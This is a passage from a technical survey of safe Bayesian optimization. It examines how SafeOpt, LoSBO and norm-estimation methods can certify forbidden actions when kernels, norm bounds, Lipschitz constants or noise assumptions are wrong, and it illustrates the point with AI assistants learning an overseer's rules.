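An engineer also can't find a good constant by trial and error. Raising β until the violations stop means causing violations first, and the safety requirement applies from the first trial. Fiedler and colleagues make this point about tuning in general. A constant that worked on one drone is some evidence about similar drones, but little evidence about a new overseer's rule.

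### What happened in the simulations

In the first experiment, Fiedler and colleagues checked only the band, without running SafeOpt. They generated 100 random functions on the interval from 0 to 1, each with norm 10 under a squared-exponential kernel. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy scores at random positions, fitted a Gaussian process to each, and checked on a fine grid whether the band with β = 2 contained the whole function.

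The model had the correct kernel and noise variance, so only the multiplier was wrong. It also had much better data than a safe learner could collect, because the 100 scores came from the whole interval, and a safe learner gets no scores from forbidden actions.

On average, the function left the band in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is about 4,450, which would occur only if the band failed every time on about 27 of the functions and never on the rest. The observed figure is not far below this maximum, so whether the band holds depends mostly on the function and much less on the noise. An overseer has only one rule and can't rely on the 27% average, because the risk is close to zero for some rules and close to 100% for others.

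A function can leave the confidence band without causing a violation. The band may lie too low, which only makes the learner overcautious, or it may miss the function at an action the learner would never consider. To count actual violations, Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt itself. They set the threshold slightly below the function's average value, so that part of the interval was forbidden, and gave the algorithm a Lipschitz constant 10% above the steepest slope they had measured. Each run started from a randomly chosen permitted action.

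On one function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs with β = 2 were unsafe. Fiedler and colleagues then replaced the constant with the computable formula, using the true norm and δ = 0.01. They call this version Real-β-SafeOpt, and none of its 10,000 runs was unsafe. With an assumed norm of 2.5 instead of 10, it had 1,338 unsafe runs, although a valid band with δ = 0.01 would allow only about 100.

They chose this function because SafeOpt violated its threshold so often. That is a fair test of a guarantee that is supposed to hold for every function, but 2,862 is not a typical result. The table gives the results for all 100 functions, again with 10,000 runs on each. The final score measures the quality of the action the algorithm would recommend at the end, with 0% at the threshold and 100% at the function's maximum.

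| Algorithm | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, all functions | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, assumed norm 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, true norm 10 | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, assumed norm 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

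About one run in 25 was unsafe with the constant multiplier. The worst of the 100 random functions is probably not the worst function of norm 10.

With an assumed norm of 2.5, the average across functions is misleading. The theorem's 1% limit on unsafe runs (δ = 0.01) applies to each function separately, and on the worst function the rate was more than 13 times as high, even though only 0.859% of runs across all functions were unsafe.

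With the true norm, none of the million runs was unsafe, although the theorem would have allowed 1%. The valid band was therefore much wider than these functions needed. It has to cover the worst case among functions of norm 10, and most randomly generated functions are not that extreme. Because of the extra width, almost a third of the runs never started (first column).

### Why a very large norm bound does not help

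An engineer who does not know the norm might assume a very large one, which protects against violations but can leave the learner unable to try anything new.

Suppose the noise variance is 0.01 and the learner has tried its seed action once. The standard deviation at that action is about 0.1. With B = 10 the multiplier is above 10, so the lower edge of the band is more than 1 below the prediction. The learner can therefore use the seed action to certify other actions only if it scores more than 1 above the threshold. With B = 20 it must score more than 2 above the threshold. The learner can repeat the seed action to narrow the band, but halving the width takes about four times as many trials.

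The spending example shows the same effect. The first purchase, for 20 dollars, scored 10. If the band had extended 10 in each direction instead of 1, its lower edge would have been at the threshold, and the assistant could not have certified even a 21-dollar purchase.

It is also hard to tell whether an assumed norm is large. Mathematicians have described the norm in several ways, for example as a kind of energy that penalizes rapid oscillation, but Fiedler and colleagues review these and find none that turns realistic prior knowledge into a numerical upper bound. Descriptions based on a function's values at finitely many points generally give only lower bounds, and they need exact values, which the learner does not have. Some later methods estimate the norm from data or calibrate the band without it, but Real-β-SafeOpt needs a correct upper bound before its first trial.

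The computable formula makes the multiplier easy to calculate once B is known, but nobody knows B. A tighter formula cannot solve this problem, although it can let the learner be less cautious. *Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression* (2025), for example, derives a tighter error bound for Gaussian noise, which lets the learner certify more actions.

### LoSBO: certifying actions without the Gaussian process

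Fiedler and colleagues' alternative is *Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization* (LoSBO). It keeps SafeOpt's loop but no longer uses the confidence band to decide what is permitted. Instead it assumes a Lipschitz constant L and a number E that the error in a score never exceeds. After the learner has tried action xₜ₋₁ and observed the score yₜ₋₁, it adds to the certified set every action x for which

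yₜ₋₁ − E − L · d(xₜ₋₁, x) ≥ h

The proof takes one line. The true score at xₜ₋₁ is at least yₜ₋₁ − E, and the score can fall by at most L · d(xₜ₋₁, x) on the way to x, so

f(x) ≥ f(xₜ₋₁) − L · d(xₜ₋₁, x) ≥ yₜ₋₁ − E − L · d(xₜ₋₁, x) ≥ h

The overseer permits every action in the seed set by assumption, and each later addition passes this test, so the certified set never contains a forbidden action if L and E are correct. The guarantee has no failure probability δ, so the learner never takes a forbidden action under those conditions, however long it runs.

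The learner still uses the Gaussian process to choose which certified action to try next. A poor kernel or a multiplier that is too small can waste trials, but neither can make the learner unsafe. Engineers can therefore tune the multiplier freely, even during a run.

LoSBO also does not need errors to average zero, so it can handle a patient who always reports half a point too much comfort, as long as E is at least half a point. With SafeOpt, repeating the question would only narrow the band around the wrong value. But to use LoSBO, someone has to know how wrong a person's report can be. On a scale from 0 to 10, E = 10 is certainly large enough, but it is useless if the threshold is above 0, because no score could then show that a new action is safe.

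LoSBO subtracts the full E from every score, so repeating an action does not help it the way it helps SafeOpt. In the spending example, with E = 1 and exact scores, LoSBO would stay at 110 dollars no matter how many times it repeated the purchase.

LoSBO also has no theorem about how much of the reachable set it will explore. SafeOpt's proof does not carry over, because it relies on using the same band for safety and exploration. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO explores badly on some unusual functions, though they found none in their experiments.

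### How LoSBO performed

LoSBO had no unsafe runs, almost always started, and reached a better final score than Real-β-SafeOpt did with the true norm. The lack of unsafe runs was expected, because Fiedler and colleagues had calculated the Lipschitz constant from each function and added 10%, which guaranteed that the proof's assumptions held. The informative result is that such a simple rule did not make the learner too cautious to find good actions.

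LoSBO's advantage comes partly from the small errors in these tests. Fiedler and colleagues drew each error uniformly between −0.01 and 0.01 and set E to 0.02. LoSBO therefore subtracted 0.02 from a score, while Real-β-SafeOpt subtracted about 1 after a single trial. With much noisier scores, LoSBO would have to subtract more each time, and the comparison might turn out differently.

They set E to twice the largest possible error to avoid false alarms. A permitted action whose true score is just above the threshold can have an observed score just below it, and an overseer who sees that score may stop the system. With the doubled E, the true score of every newly certified action exceeds the threshold by at least the largest possible error, so its observed score cannot fall below it.

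Fiedler and colleagues also gave both algorithms the wrong kernel. In one test, they used Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions than the squared-exponential kernel, and set the length scale to four times its true value. That length scale describes scores that change much more slowly than the real ones did, and Real-β-SafeOpt became unsafe again even though it used the formula. The published rates are inconsistent, since the paper gives 12.57% for all runs but only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function, whose rate cannot be lower than the average. Either figure is far above the 1% that δ was meant to guarantee. LoSBO remained safe because its test does not use the kernel.

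When the length scale was a fifth of its true value, both algorithms found worse actions. Using a squared-exponential kernel for functions generated with a Matérn kernel made almost no difference to performance as long as the length scale was right.

Like SafeOpt, LoSBO needs a finite list of actions, which becomes impractical with more than about three settings. Fiedler and colleagues therefore designed LoS-GP-UCB, which doesn't need one. Each score shows that all actions within some distance of the one tried are safe, so the algorithm can search that ball with ordinary optimization software. Unlike HdSafeBO, it keeps the full safety guarantee. In one dimension it did slightly worse than LoSBO but better than Real-β-SafeOpt. Fiedler and colleagues also ran it on test functions with up to ten inputs.

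### But nobody knows the Lipschitz constant either

LoSBO replaces one unknown number with another, the Lipschitz constant. The learner cannot safely measure this constant itself, because an estimate requires scores from different actions, and the learner can try only actions it already knows are permitted. The steepest slope may also lie among the forbidden actions or at their edge, where a safe learner has no data. Fiedler and colleagues accept this limitation and, because of it, reject methods that estimate the constant from queries.

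*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) restates the 2024 findings for control engineers, without new experiments. It argues that people can judge a Lipschitz constant but not an RKHS norm, and suggests deriving the constant from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. An overseer could even supply the constant directly by answering a question such as "Could spending ten dollars more ever lower your score by more than two points?" The answer might be wrong, but no comparable question would reveal an RKHS norm.

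The original SafeOpt needs both a norm bound and a Lipschitz constant. LoSBO drops the norm bound, which is harder to interpret, but requires a strict limit on measurement errors. Fiedler and colleagues tested Real-β-SafeOpt with wrong norms and both algorithms with wrong kernels, but they always gave LoSBO a valid Lipschitz constant, so the experiments do not show how well it copes with a bad guess. As the spending example showed, too small a constant can cause a large range of forbidden actions to be certified as safe in one step.

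The argument is also strongest for actions with a natural distance between them, such as prices or controller gains. For an assistant that writes emails, someone must first define a distance between emails, and changing one word can turn a permitted email into a forbidden one.

In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) extended LoSBO to several constraints and used it to tune the steering controller of a real self-driving Opel Astra. The car drove on a closed track, at about 55 km/h on the straights. It had to stay within two metres of its planned path and remain stable after a simulated one-metre disturbance, which they checked by setting a limit on how fast it turned.

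Before the drive, Menn and colleagues compared the new algorithm in simulation with the version of SafeOpt for several constraints, with 100 runs per experiment. Neither algorithm violated a constraint. So a SafeOpt-type algorithm with a heuristic band can work well on a realistic task, as the drone experiment had suggested. But they also cite earlier studies in which such algorithms violated constraints, including one on a race car with a single parameter to tune.

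On the real car, they first tuned one parameter in 15 trials and improved the controller's performance by 70% over its starting point. They then tuned all three parameters in 13 trials and improved performance by about 28% over that run's starting point. No trial violated a constraint, although these 28 trials are no stronger evidence than the drone's 30.

Menn and colleagues chose the Lipschitz constants using expert knowledge and simulation, which left much to their judgement. For the limit on turning, they used 3 in the simulations and 1.5 on the car. If 3 was also right for the car, they used each score to certify settings up to twice as far away as the proof allows.

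A fault in the communication protocol also caused the algorithm to receive some false measurements during the drives. Menn and colleagues treat the lack of violations as evidence that the method is robust to such errors. The proof does not guarantee this, because a false measurement can be wrong by more than E, and a single score that is too high can permanently add forbidden actions to the certified set.

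## Estimating smoothness from permitted actions: what happens when the kernel does not fit the rule

Nobody can determine an RKHS norm by inspecting an overseer's rule, and LoSBO does without the norm only if someone supplies a Lipschitz constant. The learner could estimate the norm from the scores it has already collected, but those scores all come from permitted actions, and the same problem arises in estimating a Lipschitz constant.

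### A wrong length scale, a low norm bound, a function outside the space

In the earlier example, suppose the scores of 1.0 and 0.8 at actions 0 and 1 are exact, and the margin function has norm 2 and is as low at action 1.5 as that norm allows, which is −0.13. This is below the threshold of 0, so the overseer forbids the action. The table shows what different learners decide about action 1.5 when they use a band of half-width Bσ, which is enough for exact scores.

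| Assumed length scale | Assumed norm bound B | Prediction | Lower edge | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 2 (correct) | 0.53 | −0.24 | refuses |
| 2 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.40 | certifies |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.53 | 0.07 | certifies |

A learner that assumes a length scale of 2 treats actions 1 and 1.5 as almost the same, and one that assumes a norm bound of 1.2 has already ruled out this overseer. Neither learner has evidence of its mistake, because both models fit the two scores perfectly.

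A margin function can also lie outside the kernel's space, and then no norm bound is correct. Suppose the score falls evenly from 1.0 at action 0 to 0.78 at action 1.1 and is −1 for every action beyond that. Because this function jumps, its norm is infinite at every length scale. A learner with B = 2 gives action 1.2 a lower edge of 0.41 and certifies it. A learner with B = 5 does not certify 1.2 but still certifies 1.15. Raising B further only delays the violation. A score of 0.8 certifies every action within a distance of about 0.8/B, so a learner with B = 50 approaches the jump in steps of about 0.016 and eventually crosses it, since the scores before the jump give no sign of it.

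These mismatches overlap. A single bump of height 1, made with length scale 1, has norm 1. The same bump has norm 1.18 under a kernel of length scale 1.3, and 1.89 under one of length scale 1.4. From √2 (about 1.41) upwards the norm is infinite, so the bump is outside the kernel's space even though it is perfectly smooth.

A length scale that is too short is much less dangerous. Fiedler and colleagues, in the 2021 paper that made the multiplier computable, state that the band then remains valid without any change. In fact the norm bound may have to rise, since the bump's norm is 1.23 at length scale 0.5, but the norm stays finite. The band also becomes wider, and exploration is slower.

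They tested both directions on 50 random functions, with 10,000 sets of 50 noisy scores for each. When the true length scale was 0.5 and the model used 0.2, the band always contained the function. With the two values swapped, the band failed more often than it should have for 6 of the 50 functions at δ = 0.01, and for 13 at δ = 0.0001. The multipliers in these tests were above 4, larger than the constants engineers usually choose.

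The failures appeared with only one of two ways of generating test functions. When the researchers built the functions in the usual way, as random sums of kernel bumps, they found none that went outside the band too often. Good results on random test functions may therefore be due more to how the functions were generated than to the method.

The same paper also gives a band that remains valid under the wrong kernel if the learner knows the largest difference between the wrong kernel and the right one. In the test, this band contained every function, but its average width was about 95. A function of norm 2, like the one the paper plots, stays between −2 and 2, so this band could not certify anything.

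### Estimating the norm from simulated functions

A learner could also re-estimate its norm bound as scores come in. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) extends SafeOpt to do this. After each trial, the algorithm generates 1,000 random functions, each a sum of several hundred kernel bumps. It chooses some coefficients so that every function passes through the observed scores, allowing for noise, and draws the rest at random between −1 and 1. The functions vary widely at first, but they all come close to the true one once there are many scores.

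The algorithm then calculates the norm of each random function, discards the largest norms as outliers (nearly 80 of the 1,000 with the paper's settings), and takes the largest remaining norm as its bound B. A neural network provides a second estimate, and the algorithm uses the higher of the two, but the guarantee does not depend on the network. If the new bound is higher than the previous round's, the algorithm keeps the old one, so the bound cannot rise later to correct an estimate that is too low.

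The theorem has two layers of probability because the random functions might be unrepresentative. With confidence of at least 1 − κ in the random draw, B is at least as large as the true norm with probability at least 1 − γ. The experiments used κ = 0.01, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, so with 99% confidence, a whole run is safe with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. SafeOpt guarantees 99% for the same δ, but only if the norm is already known.

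To prove this, Tokmak and colleagues assume that the norm of the true margin function and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution, as if the overseer had been picked at random from the simulated population. If real rules are rougher than the simulated functions, all 1,000 norms may be too small, and simulating a million more would not help. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that, because the true function is fixed, the assumption puts a prior on it and makes the method essentially Bayesian. They argue that SafeOpt also restricts the function in advance, and that their simulated functions take the data into account and can have norms of up to 500. That makes the method more flexible than a guess, but the guarantee still depends on how well the simulation represents overseers.

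An earlier version, *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024), instead assumed that the random functions' norms exceed the true norm on average, an assumption that is harder to interpret. It gave a guarantee for the norm estimate but no proof that the resulting algorithm was safe.

The 2025 algorithm can also estimate separate norms for small regions around the actions already tried. Tokmak and colleagues expect the largest norms in unsafe areas. Their example is a system whose distance from rest is multiplied by a constant at every step. If the constant is 0.9999, the system settles down, but if it is 1.0001, the distance grows exponentially. Local norms let the learner move faster through smooth regions and allow a finer grid of actions. But to extend the certified set, a region has to include untried actions, and the function may become steep there.

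Tokmak and colleagues first tested the estimated bound on 200 artificial functions. It was too low for only two of them, while the theorem allowed about 20 failures. But they had built these functions from kernel bumps, much like the simulated ones, so the test nearly satisfied the assumption by design. They had also drawn the scores from the whole range of actions, which gave better data than a safe learner could collect.

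The robotics experiments are more informative because nobody built the margin function from a kernel. The researchers trained controllers for six simulated machines, changed the conditions, for example by adding wind to a lunar landing, and let the new algorithm adjust up to eight numbers. It improved all six controllers without a violation. SafeOpt with a low norm bound often caused violations, including crashes of the lander, and with a high bound it mostly explored very little or stopped early. These comparisons don't show how SafeOpt would have done with a good norm bound. On a real pendulum, the new algorithm tuned two controller settings in 30 trials, all of them safe.

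*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) still assumes that the norm is known. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) assumes a known upper bound on the norm and describes this assumption as common.

### Extrapolating upward from a lower bound

*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) estimates the norm without treating the true function as a random draw. It starts from the *interpolant*, the function of smallest norm that passes exactly through all the observed scores. The true function also passes through these scores, so the interpolant's norm, which the learner can calculate, is always a lower bound on the true function's norm.

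In the example above, the interpolant through the scores at actions 0 and 1 has norm 1.03, while the true norm is 2. Adding the score of −0.13 at action 1.5, which the learner is forbidden to try, raises the interpolant's norm to exactly 2.

To get from the lower bound to the true value, Wenzel and colleagues use a version of Pythagoras' theorem. If s is the interpolant, then

‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖f − s‖²

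The last term is unknown, but it provably shrinks as the sample becomes denser. Let h be the largest distance from any action to the nearest sampled one. For Matérn and similar kernels, and a function somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, the term shrinks at least as fast as a power of h. The method therefore calculates the interpolant's norm on successively finer grids, fits the curve c − c′hᵝ to the squared norms (β here is a fitted exponent, not the width multiplier), and takes √c as the estimate. For example, if halving the spacing from 0.4 to 0.2 to 0.1 gives squared norms of 3.2, 3.6 and 3.8, the second increase is half the first, so the fitted limit is 4 and the estimated norm is 2.

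A second algorithm is meant to give an upper bound. It measures how much the interpolant changes from one grid to the next, fits a power law to these changes, and uses the fit to estimate the sum of all later changes. It uses an inequality that overestimates each change.

For the tent-shaped function |x|, whose true norm under the roughest kernel tested is 1.5275, both algorithms gave 1.5275 or 1.5276 under that kernel. Under the two smoother kernels, |x| has infinite norm, so the interpolant's norm grows without limit as the grid gets finer, which Wenzel and colleagues say is easy to detect. They also write that the second algorithm always gave an upper bound, but their results contain one exception, an estimate of 4.49873 for a sine wave whose true norm is 4.49880. The difference is far too small to matter in practice. Still, fitting a curve to finitely many grids proves nothing about the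 limit, and they call the algorithms heuristic to some extent.

This accuracy requires many exact scores. The tests used up to 513 in one dimension and 6,561 in two. Exactness matters because an interpolant reproduces every error in the scores. Under the example's kernel, a false difference of 0.1 between the scores of two actions that are 0.1 apart adds about 1 to the squared norm. If the actions are 0.01 apart, it adds about 100. So the finer grid that the method needs also makes noise more damaging.

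The grid must also cover the whole range of actions, including the forbidden ones. A learner that samples only its certified set can estimate the norm there, but that norm does not limit how steeply the score falls outside the set. Wenzel and colleagues assume safe access to the function and leave restricted access to future work. Their practical example satisfies this assumption because the function is a control rule for a chemical reactor, which a computer can evaluate without running the reactor. The method could also help when a reliable simulator of the margin function exists. A learner that queries by acting would have to take forbidden actions to collect the data the method requires.

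### An error of known size and an error of unknown size

The kernel may not need to fit the rule exactly. In *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, Bogunovic and Krause (2021) assume only that some function g with norm at most B lies within ε of the true function f at every action. They study how to find high-scoring actions, not how to avoid forbidden ones, but their confidence bands apply to both problems.

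If the learner knows ε, it can widen the band by raising the multiplier from β to

β + ε√t/√λ

where t is the number of scores and λ the noise variance in the model. Each score differs by at most ε from what g would have produced. Taken together, t such errors can shift the prediction at x by at most ε√t · σ(x)/√λ. The wider band contains g with the usual probability, and a learner that needs a lower limit for f must subtract another ε.

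The learner cannot average this error away by repeating an action, because the error is the same every time. As σ shrinks, the factor √t grows to match, so the extra width at a repeated action approaches ε. The learner loses about 2ε in total, so if ε is 0.1, it can certify new actions only from scores more than about 0.2 above the threshold. This loss is reasonable when the error is small and known.

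Bogunovic and Krause also have an algorithm for an unknown ε. It works in phases of doubling length, always tries the most uncertain remaining action, and at the end of each phase eliminates the actions that look clearly worse than the best. Its total loss compared with always taking the best action has the same bound as before, apart from logarithmic factors. But the bands it uses, which Bogunovic and Krause call "hallucinated", may be wrong. The algorithm may therefore eliminate the best action, and the proof shows only that a nearly best one survives. That is good enough when the goal is a high score, but not when the learner must stay safe, because a band that is wrong by an unknown amount can certify a forbidden action, and an action that is nearly permitted is still forbidden.

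The learner also cannot discover ε safely. Bogunovic and Krause describe a function that is zero everywhere except at one point, which an algorithm will almost surely never sample. As with the lenient and strict overseers earlier, the scores from permitted actions are the same whether or not the score drops abruptly among the untried ones. The learner therefore cannot use those scores to determine how large ε is.

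### Rules with a sharp edge

Many human rules switch abruptly from permitted to forbidden. Suppose the overseer in the spending example reports only a verdict after each purchase, which we record as 1 for permitted and −1 for forbidden. A purchase of $119.99 gets a 1 and one of $120.01 gets a −1, so the verdict falls at a rate of 100 per dollar between them. Prices closer to the limit give steeper falls, so no finite Lipschitz constant exists.

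Restricting the assistant to whole dollars makes the constant finite but useless. The verdict falls by 2 between 120 and 121 dollars, so the correct constant is 2 per dollar. A score of 1 then certifies only purchases within half a dollar, and no other whole-dollar purchase is that close. Widening the band does not help either. No continuous function can approximate a jump from 1 to −1 with an error below 1, so ε is at least 1. The learner would then need scores above 2, which this overseer never gives.

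The difficulty is that the overseer reports only yes or no. The original scores had an equally sharp limit, but they fell steadily towards it. The verdicts for the purchases at 20, 65 and 87.5 dollars are all yes, which fits a limit of 88 dollars as well as one of 200. Even a yes at 119 dollars would be the same as the one at 20, with no sign of how close the limit was.

Fitting the kernel to such answers makes the learner more confident. The usual method, maximum likelihood, chooses the length scale under which the observed scores are most probable. For two actions that both score 1, with kernel value ρ between them, it minimizes

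2/(1 + ρ) + ln(1 − ρ²)

This is 1.05 at ρ = 0.5, −0.61 at ρ = 0.9 and −2.91 at ρ = 0.99, and it falls without limit as ρ approaches 1. The best fit is therefore an infinite length scale, which treats all actions as identical. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed* (Karvonen and Oates, 2022) proves this for Matérn-type kernels and two or more identical noise-free scores. The predicted uncertainty then drops to zero everywhere, so after two yeses a learner that fits its kernel this way would certify every action.

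Cross-validation, which tests each score against a prediction from the others, fails in the same way, as does fitting the kernel's height along with its length scale. Karvonen and Oates show that assuming some noise in the scores makes the predictions stable, but in their numerical tests the fitted length scale was still infinite when the assumed noise was large enough. A prior on the length scale keeps it finite, but when the scores are identical, the prior determines the estimate, so the learner again relies on an assumption somebody made in advance.

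Graded feedback fixes this if the score starts to fall well before the edge, at a rate that someone can bound, and if errors in the score are smaller than the remaining margin. The score must also measure the quantity that determines whether an action is permitted. An overseer who rates purchases by usefulness might give a $119 purchase 10 out of 10 and then object to one for $121. For ratings to help more than verdicts here, the overseer would have to rate how close each purchase came to being unacceptable.

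Some rules have no such quantity. An assistant may send a patient's file to the patient's doctor but not to the patient's employer, and no sequence of permitted recipients leads gradually from one to the other. A learner that can ask about actions on both sides of the boundary does not need a warning.

### Similar descriptions on opposite sides of a rule

Changing one word could turn an email from permitted to forbidden, which is a problem for kernels too, because someone must decide how similar two descriptions are. For example, an overseer may permit "Delete the files we have backed up" and forbid "Delete the files we haven't backed up".

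The norm shows how costly such a pair is. Tokmak and colleagues replace SafeOpt's Lipschitz test with a distance that comes from the kernel itself. For a kernel with k(x, x) = 1, any two actions satisfy

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √(2 − 2k(x, x′))

Suppose the kernel gives the two descriptions a similarity of 0.99, and the overseer would score them 1 and −1. The square root is 0.14, so the norm must be at least 14. With a similarity of 0.999, it must be at least 45. Starting from any other action with a known score of 1, a learner that uses the correct bound of 14 will certify only descriptions whose similarity to that action is above about 0.997. One such pair anywhere in the language makes the learner this cautious everywhere. If the learner assumes a smaller norm, it may certify the forbidden description as soon as it has tried the permitted one.

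A better kernel would compare what the rule depends on, such as whether a backup exists, who receives a message, or how much money is at stake. It could give the two deletion requests a similarity near 0 while treating two differently worded requests to delete backed-up files as nearly the same. But its designer must already know which features matter to the overseer, which is part of what the learner was supposed to find out.

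A kernel that separates actions the overseer treats alike only slows learning, as a length scale that is too short does, but one that merges actions the overseer distinguishes can lead to a violation. In the extreme case, two actions share the same description, as when "Send the file to Alex" refers to a colleague on Monday and a customer on Tuesday. Their similarity is then exactly 1, so the formula forces their scores to be equal, and raising the norm bound cannot correct the model. The description has to specify which Alex is meant.

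## Tuning a robot arm under irregular noise: what the guarantee assumes about errors in feedback

A confidence band can fail even with the right kernel and a correct norm bound if errors in the scores violate the proof's assumptions. The usual proofs assume that these errors average zero, that large ones are very rare, and that one known width R describes them at every action. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume this for every safety measurement on their robots, and Stenger and colleagues still list sub-Gaussian noise among the standard conditions.

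Many kinds of feedback do not meet the guarantee's assumption about errors. In *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann give the examples of network delays and radar measurements, whose errors are occasionally enormous (*heavy-tailed* noise), and of machines whose measurement error depends on the setting they are running. An overseer could cause the first problem by sometimes typing 80 instead of 8, and the second by judging familiar purchases accurately but unusual ones almost at random.

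### Where the proof uses each assumption

Chowdhury and Gopalan's proof can be understood by imagining a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on the errors. Before each score arrives, the gambler chooses a stake g for that action. An error of ε then multiplies the wealth by exp(gε − R²g²/2). If the errors are sub-Gaussian with width R, this factor is at most 1 on average, so the gambler cannot expect to get richer.

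Each assumption rules out one way for the wealth to grow on average. With R = 1, a stake of 0.5 and normally distributed errors, the wealth grows by an average of 28% per round if the errors average 0.5 instead of zero. If they average zero but their true width at some action is 2, it grows by an average of 45% per round at that action. With heavy-tailed errors, such as those from a Student's t distribution, the average growth factor is infinite for any stake except zero. An R large enough for the noisiest action keeps the proof valid, but it also widens the band for all the other actions.

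Chowdhury and Gopalan then average the wealth of many gamblers, whose stakes are random functions drawn from a Gaussian process. This average becomes large when the errors have moved the predictions far from the truth, relative to σ. Its expected value is at most 1, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. They apply this bound at the first round in which the band fails, so it covers all rounds and they don't have to divide δ among them.

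The learner picks its actions in response to earlier scores, so the proof needs the assumption to hold for each error given everything that came before. Picking actions this way also makes the band wider. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for UCB-Style Gaussian Process Bandits via Data Thinning* (2026) uses a narrower band when the actions are chosen independently of the errors, and otherwise uses a multiplier that grows with the information gain.

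Yes-or-no answers meet the condition on large errors because an answer of 0 or 1 can only be wrong by a limited amount. *Open Problem* (2024) points out that the usual band is looser than necessary for such answers and asks for a tight one. However, the errors average zero only if f(x) is the probability that the reviewer answers yes, so the learner learns what the reviewer tends to say, which may differ from what the rule permits.

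### Drawing errors and keeping the largest

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann replace the gambling argument with simulation. They assume the learner can draw random errors from the same distribution as the real ones. At each step, the learner draws a number of these errors and uses the largest absolute value as its bound on the next real error. This applies the *scenario approach*, a method from control engineering that derives guarantees from random samples.

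The number of draws needed, m, depends on ν, the acceptable chance that the next real error exceeds the bound, and κ, the acceptable chance that the draws produce a bound that real errors exceed more often than that. The bound is the largest draw, so it is too low only if every draw falls below the level that a real error exceeds with probability ν. This happens with probability (1 − ν)ᵐ, which must be at most κ. With ν and κ both at 1%, the learner needs 0.99ᵐ ≤ 0.01, which takes 459 draws.

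This covers a single step. The learner computes a new bound at every step, so over a long run it has many chances to draw a bad one. It therefore allows step t only a share of κ:

κₜ = 6κ / (π²t²)

These shares add up to κ over infinitely many steps. The share is 0.61% at step 1, which requires 508 draws, and about 0.00006% at step 100, which requires 1,425. The number of draws rises slowly because it depends on the logarithm of κₜ. The draws take only computing time, since the learner obtains them without carrying out any action.

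The bounds ε̄₁, …, ε̄ₜ then go into the width multiplier:

βₜ = B + √(q/λ) · √(ε̄₁² + … + ε̄ₜ²)

Here B is the norm, λ is the noise variance in the regression formulas, and q is the largest eigenvalue of K(K + λI)⁻¹, which is below 1 and depends on the tried actions. An inequality in Chowdhury and Gopalan's proof shows that, for any errors, the prediction at x is wrong by at most βₜσ(x) when βₜ is computed from the true errors instead of the bounds. So the errors no longer have to average zero or have light tails, as long as the bounds are large enough.

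The 1% for ν applies to each step separately. Over 100 independent errors, the chance that at least one exceeds its bound can be as high as 63%. The band can still hold, because the multiplier adds up all the bounds and most errors are far smaller than their bounds, but one enormous error can use up that margin. The paper's theorem nevertheless guarantees safety over the whole run with probability 1 − ν, which does not follow from a proof that controls each step separately. A learner could control 100 steps together by dividing ν by 100. That raises the number of draws at step 100 to about 143,000 and, for normal errors, raises the typical bound from about 3.5 to 4.6 standard deviations.

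### Two artificial functions and a simulated arm

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann set ν to 10% and κ to 0.1% in all their experiments. With these values, a single function requires 71 draws at step 1.

They first used a random function of norm 1, a threshold that forbade 40% of the actions, and errors spread evenly between −0.001 and 0.001. Both their algorithm and one with the usual sub-Gaussian band stayed safe and found good actions, and theirs had no visible disadvantage with these bounded errors.

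In the second test, the errors were drawn from a Student's t distribution with ten degrees of freedom and multiplied by |a|/5 for action a, so they were heavy-tailed and grew with the size of the action. The algorithm with the usual band tried forbidden actions, while the one with the new band explored more cautiously and stayed safe. But the usual band had a width of R = 0.00001, and at a = 0.5 the errors had a standard deviation of about 0.11, roughly 11,000 times as large. Such a band would be far too narrow even for normal errors, so the test shows the danger of a wrong R but not how much the heavy tails contributed to the failure.

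A simulated Franka Emika robot arm had to move to a target. The learner tuned two numbers that determine how the controller weighs accuracy against effort. The score rewarded reaching the target quickly with little effort, and the safety constraint required the distance to the target to shrink enough. The task was hard because the best-scoring settings were close to violating the constraint. Starting from one safe setting, the learner found a better controller in 200 trials without violating the constraint.

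For the arm, however, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann assumed normally distributed noise with a variance of 0.0001 at every setting. The experiment shows that a learner can still make progress on a realistic task with the wider band, but the evidence on irregular noise comes only from the artificial function.

### What the method costs

The learner must be able to draw samples from the true error distribution. An engineer might collect these for a sensor by measuring a known quantity many times. For a human overseer, someone would need a collection of past answers along with the correct ones. If those answers came from routine purchases, they would be little help in estimating the errors people make near the limit, where a wrong answer matters most.

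The band also stays wide. If every bound is about the same size, the noise part of the multiplier grows like √t, which cancels the narrowing that comes from repeating an action, as with Bogunovic and Krause's widened band. The band at that action therefore never becomes much narrower than one error bound on each side. With the usual band, the errors in repeated scores average out. *Efficient Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization for Risk-Aware AutoRL* (2026) relies on this when errors differ between actions. Repeating an action k times divides the noise variance of its average score by k, and the algorithm stops repeating an action once it is clearly worse than the best one so far.

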